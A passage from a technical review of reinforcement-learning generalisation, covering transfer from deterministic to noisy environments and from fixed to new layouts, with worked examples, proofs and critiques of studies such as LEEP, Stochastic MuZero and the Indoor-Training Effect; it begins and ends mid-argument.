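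In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well when a test forced them off their usual route, while agents trained on Q-values did badly. In the corridor, rescaling the advantages within each batch removed the benefit. Most versions of PPO do this, which may be why PPO failed in the earlier maze tests. Suau draws no conclusions about larger problems.

### Not knowing which environment it is in

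Better features would not solve the whole problem. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a limited set of training environments changes the kind of problem the agent faces in testing, even if it can see the full state. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's training data D come from a limited set of contexts, such as 200 game levels. Many different environments M fit these data equally well and differ only in contexts the agent has not met.
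2. Given a prior belief about which environments are likely, the data determine a probability P(M | D) for each one.
3. In testing, the agent acts in one of these environments. It sees the state s but not which M it is in.
4. The full situation is therefore the pair (M, s), of which the agent observes only s. M stays fixed throughout the episode. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden.
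5. A policy's expected test score equals its expected score in this POMDP, so the best policy for testing is the one that solves the POMDP.
6. Solving a POMDP generally requires memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about M. Among policies without memory, the best may have to choose at random. Standard training looks for the best policy in the environments it has, where neither is necessary.

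Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent names the item of clothing in a picture. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. In training, the best policy is to give the correct label on the first guess. When a DQN agent trained this way guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated that guess forever.

Suppose the labels "shirt", "coat" and "dress" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a new picture. An agent that always answers "shirt" never finishes 30% of such episodes. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. The best policy without memory picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's probability, and makes about 1.6 wrong guesses on average. All three agents would have perfect scores on training pictures they had learned.

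How randomly an agent should act depends on how uncertain it is. It should act decisively in familiar situations and try alternatives in unfamiliar ones. A fixed amount of randomness everywhere does not achieve this, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can leave a policy arbitrarily far below the best one.

The argument applies better to layout randomness than to transition randomness. An agent that has seen 200 lakes has good reason to be unsure where the holes are in the next one. But if it has moved down from one square 100 times without slipping, it has overwhelming evidence that the ice there is not slippery, because the chance of this at the default setting is (1/3)¹⁰⁰. The formal result assumes that the training data come from the same environment as the test, so it covers a change in the rules only if the agent's prior allows for one. Still, a slip can take the agent to squares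 it has never tried, where it does have reason to be uncertain.

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, an algorithm that trains four policies on different random subsets of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. Where the four disagree, the combined policy assigns probability to several actions. They compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels. LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained random policy. LEEP avoided this decline.

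### Four fixed networks against endless new ones

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) compares training on a few fixed network layouts with training on new ones each time. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In the paper's simulator, the agent must gain full control of two sensitive machines in a network of five to eight. It can scan a machine to learn what software it runs, or try an exploit that works only against particular software. The agent loses one point for each scan and three for each exploit it tries, and gains 100 for each sensitive machine it fully controls.

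One group of agents trained on four fixed networks, one of each size, while the other got a newly generated network every episode. Both used PPO with a running record of everything they had discovered so far, and trained for a million steps in each of five runs. The agents trained on fixed networks averaged 195 points on those networks, but Simon and colleagues report that they failed "catastrophically" on 100 new ones. The agents trained on generated networks scored lower in training, averaging 167 points, but kept that average on new networks.

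Simon and colleagues plot the failing agents' test scores without giving the numbers, so the exact transfer gap is unknown. They attribute the failure to memorisation. Scanning a given machine in a fixed network always gives the same result, so an agent can learn which action to take after each observation without learning what the scans mean.

These agents were probably not following fixed lists of moves. Exploits fail 10% of the time in both versions of the simulator, so a reliable agent has to notice a failure and try again. The agents could handle the transition randomness they had trained with, but they failed when the layout changed.

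### Do training scores predict test scores?

Two studies of simulated robots examined this question directly. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents on varying numbers of random seeds and tested them on 100 other seeds. Each seed fixes a starting state and, in some tasks, the position of a goal. In Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, they also added random noise to the agent's observations during testing. Scores are negative, rounded here to whole points, and closer to zero is better.

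| Training seeds | Test score, no noise | Test score, noise variance 0.1 | Test score, noise variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99 | −106 | −115 |
| 2 | −74 | −85 | −100 |
| 5 | −52 | −69 | −106 |
| 10 | −53 | −73 | −103 |
| 100 | −50 | −64 | −94 |

Without noise, training on five starting arrangements (seeds) worked nearly as well as training on 100. Varied starts helped less against noise, which was absent from training. The 100-seed agent's lead over the one-seed agent shrank from 49 points without noise to 21 at the highest noise level. Noise lowered the 100-seed agent's score by 44 points and the one-seed agent's by only 16, simply because the one-seed agent's score was already lower without noise.

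In a harder version with five boxes, only one of which counted, even training on 100 seeds did not close the gap between training and test scores. With a single seed, the test score rose early and then fell as the agent kept fitting its one training case. In CartPole, there was no such gap when the agent received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but there was a clear one when it received images. This fits Song and colleagues' account, since images contain many more irrelevant features that the agent can rely on.

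Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the move from deterministic to random transitions directly. They measured how an agent trained without noise scores when tested with it, which the Atari and STORI experiments did not. The table gives average scores for PPO on Walker2d across 12 trained policies, each tested for 20 episodes. Starting states varied in both training and testing. The noise affected the agent's sensor readings, its motor commands, or physical properties such as friction and wind, which changed at every step. Drops and gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

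| Noise in | Trained and tested without noise | Trained without, tested with | Trained and tested with | Performance drop | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 3,724 | 2,522 | 3,036 | 1,202 | 514 |
| Motor commands | 3,679 | 2,096 | 3,044 | 1,583 | 948 |
| Physical properties | 3,756 | 3,134 | 3,225 | 623 | 92 |

Training with noisy motor commands would have avoided about 60% of the performance drop they caused. Training with changing physical properties would have avoided only 15% of the corresponding drop, and Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit from it. Both are forms of transition randomness, so knowing only that a test environment has random transitions isn't enough to predict how much deterministic training will lower performance.

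Training scores were a poor guide to these results. Agents that trained with sensor noise averaged 1,424 in training, compared with 3,129 for agents that trained without it, yet they did better in the noisy test. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because noise makes the training environment harder. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared seven variants of PPO, which differed in features such as network size. They correlated the variants' training scores with their total test scores over a range of noise levels, for five robots and four kinds of test. Three of the tests added noise, and one altered physical properties that stayed fixed during each episode. The correlation was negative in 18 of the 20 cases, reaching −0.95 for the HalfCheetah robot with sensor noise.

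With only seven variants, most of these correlations are individually too weak to distinguish from chance. Only three pass the usual 5% threshold, and the 20 cases are not independent because they all include the same variants. There is therefore stronger evidence that high training scores fail to identify robust agents than that they signal fragile ones. Song and colleagues found that training scores were also a poor guide to performance on new layouts. They trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Thirteen of the networks reached the same training score of 10 but scored anywhere from 3 to 6.5 on new levels.

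## When randomness changes which policy is best

Memorised sequences and poor coverage both result from incomplete learning, so an agent could avoid them by visiting every state, trying every action and learning every Q-value exactly during training. It could still choose badly when transitions are random, because the best policy without randomness may not be the best policy with it.

### A path along a cliff

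Suppose an agent must walk to a goal and loses one point per step. A 5-step path runs along the edge of a cliff, and a 9-step path stays well away from it. In training every step goes as intended, so the agent is right to take the edge path, where it loses 5 points, over the safe path, where it loses 9.

In the test, each step has probability p of slipping sideways. A slip on the safe path does no harm, but a slip on the edge path is a fall. A fall costs 100 points, can happen only once, and doesn't change the number of steps. The chance of taking all five steps without slipping is (1 − p)⁵, so the expected costs are

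edge path: 5 + 100 [1 − (1 − p)⁵]

safe path: 9

The safe path loses fewer points on average once the chance of a fall exceeds 4%. If p is the chance of a slip at each step, this happens when (1 − p)⁵ < 0.96, or p > 1 − 0.96^(1/5) ≈ 0.0081. A slip chance of about 0.8% per step is therefore enough to make the safe path the better choice. If the penalty for a fall were 1,000 points, 0.08% would be enough.

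| Slip chance per step | Cost of edge path | Cost of safe path | Performance drop of the edge-path agent | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 27.6 | 9 | 22.6 | 18.6 |

The transfer gap here assumes that the comparison agent, trained with slips, finds the better path. Below the threshold, the agent trained without slips loses points but could not have done better. As the slip probability rises above the threshold, nearly all of the loss soon comes from taking the wrong path.

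More exploration in training would not correct the choice. A Q-learning agent would learn that stepping off the edge loses 100 points, but it would still learn to walk along the edge without stepping off, which is the correct policy in its training environment.

### How much can a small change in the rules cost?

The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much one policy's value can differ between two environments. The limit depends on the total variation distance between their distributions over next states, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let d be the largest such distance over all states and actions. When the training environment is deterministic, d is the largest probability that an action has an outcome other than the one seen in training. This makes d equal to p on the cliff and 2/3 on the slippery lake.

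Take a fixed policy, rewards between 0 and Rmax that are the same in both environments, and a discount factor γ below 1. Write V_D(s) and V_N(s) for the policy's value from state s in the deterministic and the random environment, and P_D and P_N for the transition probabilities under that policy. The proof has five steps:

1. In each environment, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state.
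2. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P_N V_D then gives V_D − V_N = γ Σ (P_D − P_N) V_D + γ Σ P_N (V_D − V_N), with both sums over next states.
3. No value can exceed Rmax (1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rmax / (1 − γ). Moving a share d of the probability therefore changes the average of V_D by at most d Rmax / (1 − γ), which limits the first sum.
4. Let Δ be the largest difference between V_D and V_N in any state. The second sum is an average of such differences, so it cannot exceed Δ. Hence Δ ≤ γ d Rmax / (1 − γ) + γΔ.
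5. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γ d Rmax / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, d = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the lemma tells us almost nothing about the effect of a 1% change in the rules.

Part of the problem is the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it charges for a fresh share d of misplaced probability at every step, and soon charges for more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. After t steps at least (1 − d)ᵗ of the probability is still shared, which leads to a smaller bound:

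Δ ≤ Rmax [ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d)) ]

For the same numbers, this bound is about 50, and no smaller bound is possible. Lobel and Parr's worst case has two states. In the first environment, the agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 per step. In the second environment, each step also has a 1% chance of moving the agent permanently to the other state, where the reward is always 0. This lowers the value of the rewarding state from 100 to about 50.

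The agent in that example loses 50 points, but its transfer gap is zero because it has no choice to make. A gap appears if the agent has a second option at the start, a state that gives a reward of 0.99 per step and never fails. Without randomness, the first option is worth 100 and the second 99, so the agent correctly picks the first. Randomness, a 1% change in the rules, lowers the first option's value to about 50 and leaves the second at 99, so the agent now gets about 49 points less than it would by picking the second. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from optimising in the wrong environment is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy, so here it is at most 99.5 points out of 100.

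The same 1% of slips could also do no harm, for instance if they only moved the agent between equally good states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma with a looser constant that averages the distance over the states and actions the policy visits, so ice in a corner the agent never enters doesn't affect it. Even this version depends only on how often slips happen, not on what they lead to. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to look for improvements in training, since they can't come from a better proof.

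### Noise that leaves the best policy unchanged

In control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems, the deterministic solution sometimes stays optimal however strong the noise is. This happens when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the noise is additive with an average of zero.

A one-step example shows why. A vehicle is at position x, the controller moves it by u, and noise w moves it further, to x + u + w. The cost is the square of the final position plus the square of the effort, (x + u + w)² + u². If w has mean zero and variance σ², the expected cost is

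(x + u)² + u² + σ²

The noise adds σ² to the expected loss, which doesn't depend on u, so the best move is u = −x/2 with or without noise. From x = 4, the controller moves by −2, and its expected loss is 8 without noise or 11 if σ² is 3. The performance drop is 3 and the transfer gap is zero.

Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, give the argument for many steps and many dimensions. The lowest achievable cost after the last decision is again a quadratic function of the state plus a constant, so the same reasoning applies to the decision before it and to every earlier one. Certainty equivalence means replacing random quantities with their averages and solving the resulting deterministic problem. In this case, the resulting policy is also optimal for the random problem.

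The result applies to closed-loop policies, so an agent trained without noise benefits only if it has learned the rule for u rather than a fixed list of actions. The noise must also be independent of the action. If the noise grows with the size of the action, so that w has variance σ²u², the expected cost becomes (x + u)² + u² + σ²u² and the best action shrinks to −x / (2 + σ²).

The result can also fail when the state or the controls are limited. The cost function then consists of several quadratic pieces, and near a boundary between pieces, how much noise adds to the expected cost depends on where the controller steers. Chuang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the states from which the deterministic solution is still optimal. For a building heated and cooled through its floor slabs, these states covered the entire operating range. The cliff is an extreme version of such a limit.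 A slip loses the agent 100 points at the edge and none a few steps away, so the agent can reduce the expected loss from noise by moving away from the edge.

### The drunken spider

Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied a class of problems in which the best route depends on the noise level. In one example, a spider wants to get home across a lake and can either take a narrow bridge or walk around the lake. The bridge is shorter, but the spider is drunk and sways at random as it walks.

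In the mathematical version, the spider moves forward at constant speed and controls only its sideways position x:

dx = u dt + dξ

Here u is the steering and dξ is random sway with variance ν per unit of time. The penalty for steering is ½Ru² per unit of time, where R is a constant, and the penalty for touching the water is infinite. The bridge is 0.2 wide and takes 4 units of time to cross. In that time, an unsteered spider would typically wander √(4ν) sideways. This is 0.06 when ν is 0.001 and 0.63 when ν is 0.1, more than six times the distance from the middle of the bridge to the water.

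Kappen showed that the lowest expected cost from a given position can be written as a path integral, a sum over all the paths the spider might take:

J = −λ log Σ exp(−S / λ), with λ = νR

S is the total cost of a path. When ν is tiny, the lowest-cost path outweighs all others and J is its cost, as in the deterministic problem. When ν is larger, many paths contribute, and a route contributes more if the paths close to it also have low costs. Most paths close to the bridge end in the water and contribute nothing.

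At ν = 0.001 the spider should take the bridge from any starting point nearer to it than the far shore of the lake. At ν = 0.1 a spider on the bridge would almost certainly drown, so it should walk around the lake. It should also keep some distance from the shore, although the deterministic solution runs right along it. *Topology-Guided Path Integral Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control in Cluttered Environment* (2016) found the same switch in a simulated robot, which went through a narrow slit between obstacles under low noise and took a detour under high noise.

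Noise can also change when an agent should commit itself. In another of Kappen's examples, a particle must pass through one of two tiny openings, at x = 1 and x = −1, after a time T. The best steering is

u = (1/T) [ tanh(x / νT) − x ]

Suppose x is 0.5 and T is 2. Without noise, the particle should steer towards the nearer opening with u = 0.25. With ν = 1, the formula gives u = −0.13, so the particle should steer back towards the middle. Noise may well carry it to the other side before it arrives, so steering towards one opening early wastes effort. It should stay near the middle until T falls below 1/ν and then choose an opening. An agent trained without noise would know the openings and the cost of steering perfectly but would still steer in the wrong direction.

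### Planning with one outcome per action

Some agents plan with a model of their environment that predicts the outcome of each action. If the model can predict only one outcome per action, the agent's plans go wrong in random environments for the same reason. The kind of error depends on which outcome the model predicts.

*Climber* (Thiébaux and Little, 2008) is a small test problem in which randomness changes which policy is best. Someone is stuck on a roof. They can climb down alone, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall, or call for help and then use a ladder, which always works. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action leaves out the fall. Climbing down alone takes one action instead of two, so a planner using that model chooses it.

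A model can instead keep every outcome but let the planner choose which one happens, as if the climber could choose not to fall. This leads to the same bad plan. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), which explains earlier work by Little and Thiébaux, describes a fix that gives each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Climbing alone now has a penalty of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and the ladder has none. The fix solves this problem but still gives inferior plans in many others.

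These crude methods can still do very well. FF-Replan, a planner that kept one outcome per action and replanned whenever something unexpected happened, won the 2004 international competition for planning under uncertainty. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, explain that many of the competition's problems suited it. In the block-stacking problems, for example, a failed action never put the goal out of reach, so the planner could always try again. In problems with such dead ends, it failed most trials because deleting the fatal outcomes left it "completely unaware of them". A later version that kept every outcome outperformed all the entrants in the 2006 competition, partly because it could handle larger problems and partly because some problems that looked dangerous needed little care.

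Instead of following a memorised sequence, FF-Replan makes a new plan whenever an action has an unexpected outcome. It has a sensible plan from each state it reaches, but it never plans to avoid states where an unexpected outcome would be fatal. According to *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a planner that ignores probabilities misses the best plan when there are several routes to the goal, the agent's choices affect which one it takes, and some choice along the way changes the risk of a dead end. In that analysis, the best plan is the one most likely to succeed. Where steps and accidents are penalised, as on the cliff, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a dead end.

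Learned models add a further difficulty, since a network trained to make a single prediction may blend several outcomes into one that never happens. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained agents inside a learned model of each game, which made its predictions from only the last four frames. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same every time the player has beaten a group of opponents, but different opponents come next, so no single prediction can be right every time. Earlier video models had produced a blurred mixture in such cases. Kaiser and colleagues' best model draws one possibility at random and shows it sharply, and it led to clearly better agents than the deterministic models they tried. When they trained the system with sticky actions, it learned to allow for them, and in most games the results were very similar to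 those without them.

A model that predicts only rewards, not images, can also mislead a planner. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6 points or go through a door that is equally likely to lead to a prize or a trap. After going through, the agent sees which it is and can grab it or leave. Grabbing a prize earns 1 point, grabbing a trap loses 1, and leaving earns nothing. A competent agent grabs only prizes, so in its records "door, then grab" has always earned 1. A model that learns from these records to predict reward from the sequence of actions will predict 1 for "door, then grab", so the planner chooses the door. The door is worth only 0.5 on average, because half the time the agent finds a trap and has to leave with nothing.

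*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this error in MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and searches through possible sequences of moves. MuZero still did surprisingly well in the paper's random environments. One reason is that a learned policy guides its search away from misleading branches if the actions leading to them were uncommon in past play.

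Stochastic MuZero, introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, allows an action to have more than one possible outcome. The action first leads deterministically to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the program selects an action, and chance nodes, where it draws an outcome according to the learned probabilities. An action's estimated value therefore reflects bad outcomes in proportion to their predicted probability. The program learns to represent outcomes without being given a list of them. During training, a separate network assigns what happened next to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is.

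Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and in the sliding-tile game 2048. Its average score in 2048 was about 510,000 points, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022). Julian Schrittwieser (2022), a co-author of the Stochastic MuZero paper, reports that the learned model of backgammon had 21 chance outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which has no randomness, the model used only one outcome.

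The result in Go matters most for transfer. A model that can represent chance will still learn deterministic dynamics if it trains in a deterministic environment. If Stochastic MuZero had trained on the cliff without slips, it would have learned that each step has one outcome, and its search would have chosen the path along the edge.

### What deterministic training cannot reveal

No improvement in learning from the same deterministic experience can remove this obstacle. The argument has five steps:

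1. A zero-shot method produces its policy from experience in the deterministic environment D and from whatever assumptions its designer built in. It gets no data from the test environment.
2. Two random environments, N₁ and N₂, can both turn into D when their noise is switched off. On the cliff, N₁ could have a slip chance of 0.5% and N₂ one of 5%.
3. Experience in D is the same whichever of the two comes later. The method therefore produces the same policy for both or, if it involves chance, the same probabilities over policies.
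4. N₁ and N₂ can have different best policies, with no policy that is best in both. The edge path is best at 0.5% and the safe path at 5%.
5. The method therefore falls short of the best possible score in at least one of them, unless an added assumption favours the right one, and then it falls short if the other comes.

Compared with the best path in each environment, an agent that takes the edge path loses nothing in N₁ and 18.6 points in N₂. One that takes the safe path loses about 1.5 points in N₁ and nothing in N₂. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss loses points on average in both environments.

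Memory would not let an agent notice slips and adapt in time on the cliff, because the agent has to choose a path before its first step, and its first slip on the edge is a fall. If the walk began with 20 steps on harmless ground, the agent would slip at least once in 64% of episodes in N₂ and in 10% of those in N₁. Whether it slipped would be useful evidence, but not enough to make the right choice every time. The agent would also need to know that if it slips on harmless ground, it could slip on the edge too. It never slipped in training, so the designer would have to supply this knowledge as well.

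The missing information may be quite small. An agent that has explored D thoroughly knows where each action leads, including the step off the edge. If its designer also knows the probability that each action replaces another, the formula for STORI's Type 1 randomness gives the test environment's full transition function, and the agent can work out the best policy without ever going there. If the designer knows only a range of slip probabilities, the agent can aim for the best average or the best worst case across that range. SARSA builds in an assumption about slips by accident. With ε at 0.05 and four actions, an exploring agent steps off the edge by mistake 1.25% of the time, which is above the threshold, so SARSA would favour the safe path even if the test had no slips. Reward terms that encourage varied actions also build in an assumption about disturbances.

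Theoretical work on related problems reaches similar conclusions. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) considers agents that train on environments drawn from a distribution and are tested on another draw. Without interaction in the test environment or special knowledge of how the environments are related, an agent can aim for the best average score but cannot realistically be near the best in each one. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove a different kind of limit. Finding a policy that works in all of a set of environments can take an impractical amount of data in the worst case, even if the environments have very similar rules and rewards and share an optimal policy. Step 4 doesn't hold there, which shows that success can be hard to achieve even when one policy is best everywhere.

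### Why new layouts are different

If only the layout changes, the argument fails at step 4. Treat the layout as part of the state, as *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020) does when it describes different arrangements of keys, doors and obstacles as different initial states. A new distribution of layouts then changes p₀ and nothing else. A policy's average score is

J(π) = Σ p₀(s) V(s), summed over all starting states s

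where V(s) is the policy's value from s. Lobel and Parr use the standard definition of an optimal policy, which is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy maximizes every term of the sum at once, so it is optimal whatever the probabilities p₀ are. Two test environments with the same rules but different random layouts therefore have a best policy in common. On the lake without slips, that policy is to look at the map and take a shortest route that avoids the holes.

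This works only if the agent can see the layout. Otherwise the conflict in step 4 returns.

The agent also has to learn the shared policy from few layouts, perhaps only one. Experience on one map doesn't rule out that a hole elsewhere on the board is harmless, so the agent still has to assume that holes behave the same way everywhere. When the rules are unchanged, that assumption is true, and a single training map can contain everything the agent needs to know about ice, holes and goals. No similar assumption lets the agent work out how often it will slip at test time, because training without noise is consistent with any slip chance.

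## When training without noise gives the better agent

An agent that trains with the test noise can learn how often its moves go wrong, which it cannot learn from deterministic training. But it also has to learn everything else through that noise. If the noise hinders its learning more than this information helps, an agent trained without noise scores higher in the noisy test, and the transfer gap is negative.

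*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training without noise can give the better agent for a noisy test environment in many versions of three simple games. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes better indoors than on a windy court, and then play better in the wind too. Bono's master's thesis, *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had already reported the effect in Pac-Man.

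### Two agents, sixty variants

Bono and colleagues wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout instead of using the Atari originals. In their Pac-Man, the player earns 20 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the grid, and loses 1 point per step and 200 if a ghost catches it. (The paper's supplement instead gives 10 points per pellet and a loss of 500 for being caught.) They made 60 variants by changing the grid, the noise, and the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle.

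| Game | Grids | Variants without added noise | Variants with added noise | Variants with teleporting ghosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 | 9 | 18 | 6 | 33 |
| Pong | 2 | 6 | 12 | none | 18 |
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 6 | none | 9 |

The often-quoted figure of 60 therefore overstates the number of noisy tests, since 18 of the variants have no added noise.

In each comparison, two agents are tested in the same noisy game. The noise-trained agent (πN in the formula for the transfer gap) also trains in that game, while the clean-trained agent (πD) trains without the added noise. Bono and colleagues call them the Learnability agent and the Generalization agent, respectively.

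Both agents use tabular Q-learning or SARSA, with either ε-greedy or Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), so it chooses actions with higher Q-values more often. The constant τ is 1.5, the learning rate is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.9. Each agent trains for 1,000 episodes, with 10 test episodes after every 10 training episodes, and each result is an average over 500 agents.

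The noise-free versions of Pac-Man and Pong still have random transitions. Pac-Man's own moves always work as intended, but the ghosts move at random. Some choose every open direction with equal probability, and others favour the direction that brings them closer to the player. The opposing paddle in Pong also moves at random. For these two games, the experiment therefore measures transfer from less random transitions to more random ones. Breakout comes closest to a deterministic training environment, because it has only a ball, the agent's paddle and bricks.

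### How the noise works

The noise changes the transition function directly. If the game has n states, the new probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is

P_N(s′ | s, a) = [ n P_D(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′) ] / [ n + Σ δ ]

Here P_D is the transition function of the clean game, and δ(s′) is a random number for each possible next state s′. The denominator sums over all next states so that the probabilities add up to 1. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). Bono and colleagues describe drawing new ones before each game.

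According to Bono's thesis, the original probability is multiplied by n because every state receives a little noise. Without this factor, the total noise in a large game would far outweigh the probability of the few outcomes that the rules allow, and moves would almost never work.

Half the draws from such a distribution are negative, and a state that was previously out of reach cannot have a negative probability. The formula leaves the treatment of these cases open. If the program sets them to zero and rescales the rest, the average contribution per state is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. The total probability of an outcome that the noise has added is then

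h ≈ 0.4σ / (1 + 0.4σ)

which is about 4% at low noise and 17% at high noise. On those steps the game jumps to a state that may have nothing to do with the chosen move. According to MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, more noise made ghosts more likely to teleport to other squares, so the games were not realistic.

### Which agent wins

On the hardest Pac-Man grid with randomly moving ghosts, the agent trained without noise scored higher than the noise-trained agent at both noise levels, with both learning algorithms and both kinds of exploration. It also did better on all three grids when the ghosts tended to follow the player. In Pong and Breakout, Bono and colleagues describe it as equal to or better than the noise-trained agent.

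The noise-trained agent did better in some cases, including the easiest Pac-Man grid with randomly moving ghosts, where it was ahead by the end of training. This fits the idea that noise mainly slows learning, since 1,000 episodes may be enough to learn an easy grid despite the noise but not a hard one.

Bono and colleagues also changed how the characters behaved without using the noise formula. In a test with teleporting ghosts, agents trained with ordinary random ghosts beat agents trained with teleporting ghosts. In Pong, agents trained against a different kind of paddle beat agents trained against the test paddle, by a smaller margin. The paper's text and figure captions differ on which paddle the agents trained against, but both paddles are random, so the experiment does not test deterministic training in either case.

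The results appear as learning curves, without a table of scores, so the size of the transfer gap is hard to judge. Most of the differences have p-values below 0.001, but with 500 agents in each group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough for that. The evidence that training without noise often gives the better agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that the advantage is large.

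The evidence for DQN is weaker. In the supplement, Bono and colleagues report results "consistent" with the others, from 50 agents that each trained for 10,000 episodes, but only on Pac-Man. The supplement plots the scores without giving numbers, and the paper's discussion still lists deep reinforcement learning as an open question. As of December 2026, no independent replication of the effect appears to have been published, either with tabular methods or with neural networks.

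### Did both agents explore the same states?

Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in coverage. They sorted all the state-action pairs that the agents visited in training into three groups: those that both agents visited, those that only the noise-trained agent visited (a share P_L), and those that only the clean-trained agent visited (a share P_G). Their measure of how much exploration differed is

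D = P_L + P_G

If the noise-trained agent visited 1,000 pairs, the clean-trained agent visited 900, and 850 were common to both, they visited 1,050 distinct pairs between them. D is then (150 + 50) / 1,050, or 19%.

On the Pac-Man grid where the clean-trained agent won, the two agents had visited almost exactly the same pairs. On the grid where it lost, many pairs had been visited by only one agent. On average across the Pac-Man variants, D was significantly higher where the noise-trained agent won, and the same was true in Pong. Bono and colleagues conclude that clean training works better when both agents explore the same states, and that noisy training works better when it leads the agent to states that clean training does not.

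They also correlated D with the difference in reward between the agents. The Spearman coefficient, which compares rankings, was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. The published paper defines the reward difference as the clean-trained agent's score minus the noise-trained agent's. With that definition, a positive coefficient means the clean-trained agent does better when exploration differs more, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

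The most likely explanation is a mistake in the definition. In the extended version that includes the supplement, Bono and colleagues subtract the same two coefficients in the opposite order, so a positive number favours the noise-trained agent. That order agrees with the group averages and the text. The supplement doesn't settle which order is correct, because it adds more plots of the visited pairs but not the data needed to recalculate the coefficients.

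Even with the sign corrected, the correlations are modest. D accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ranking of reward differences in Pac-Man and 7% in Pong (the squared correlations). Bono and colleagues give p-values below 0.005 for both. Pong's coefficient of 0.26 would normally need more than 100 data points to produce such a low p-value, but there are only 18 Pong variants, or 72 combinations of variant, algorithm and exploration method. The calculation probably included several related results from the same setting, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

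D is also a crude measure of coverage. It rises when the clean-trained agent visits extra pairs, which should help that agent if anything. It counts a pair visited once the same as a pair visited a thousand times, and it ignores whether the pair matters in the test. The extended version says the reward gap is "driven by" differences in exploration, but the published paper reports only an association, which is all the data support.

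### What uniform noise does to the best policy

Similar exploration explains why the agent trained without noise need not be at a disadvantage, but not why the best policy for the noise-free game should still be good in the noisy one. A simplified version of the noise shows why it might be.

Suppose that on each step, with probability h, the game jumps to a state picked uniformly from all n states, whatever the action. Otherwise the rules of the clean game apply. The average reward r(s, a) stays the same, and the game never ends.

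1. The noisy transition function is P_N(s′ | s, a) = (1 − h) P_D(s′ | s, a) + h/n.
2. Write V(s) for the best achievable value of state s in the noisy game, and M for the average of V over all states. Then V(s) = max [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − h) Σ P_D(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] + γhM, with the maximum over actions. The last term is the value of a jump. It is the same for every action, so it stands outside the maximum.
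3. Now take the clean game, but with the lower discount factor γ(1 − h). Its best values W satisfy W(s) = max [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − h) Σ P_D(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ].
4. The two equations differ only by a constant. Substituting V(s) = W(s) + c into step 2 shows that it holds for every state if c = γhW̄ / (1 − γ), where W̄ is the average of W.
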